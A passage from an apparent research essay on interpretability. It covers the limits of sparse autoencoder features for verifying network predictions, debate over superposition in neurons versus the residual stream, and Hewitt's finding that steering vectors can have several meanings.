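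The proof does not require the autoencoder to reconstruct the layer accurately, because the original network still computes the scores. But fixing a feature's state does not usually fix the state of any of the network's own neurons, so the verifier has more cases to split. The feature also cannot be a cause of the prediction, because it has no outgoing connections.

The gain in readability may also be small. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The residual stream is the running vector to which each layer of a transformer adds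 its output. If Linsefors is right, learned features would be most useful for patterns over the residual stream, which has no on/off states of its own.

Learned features may not have a single meaning either. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added to the model's internal values. A condition that only requires such a vector to be active would not distinguish the four tasks. Limiting the strength to an interval would separate them. A harder case is that two vectors that each steer towards their own task can, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third. Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so the results show that this is possible but not how often it happens with features that a model uses on ordinary text.
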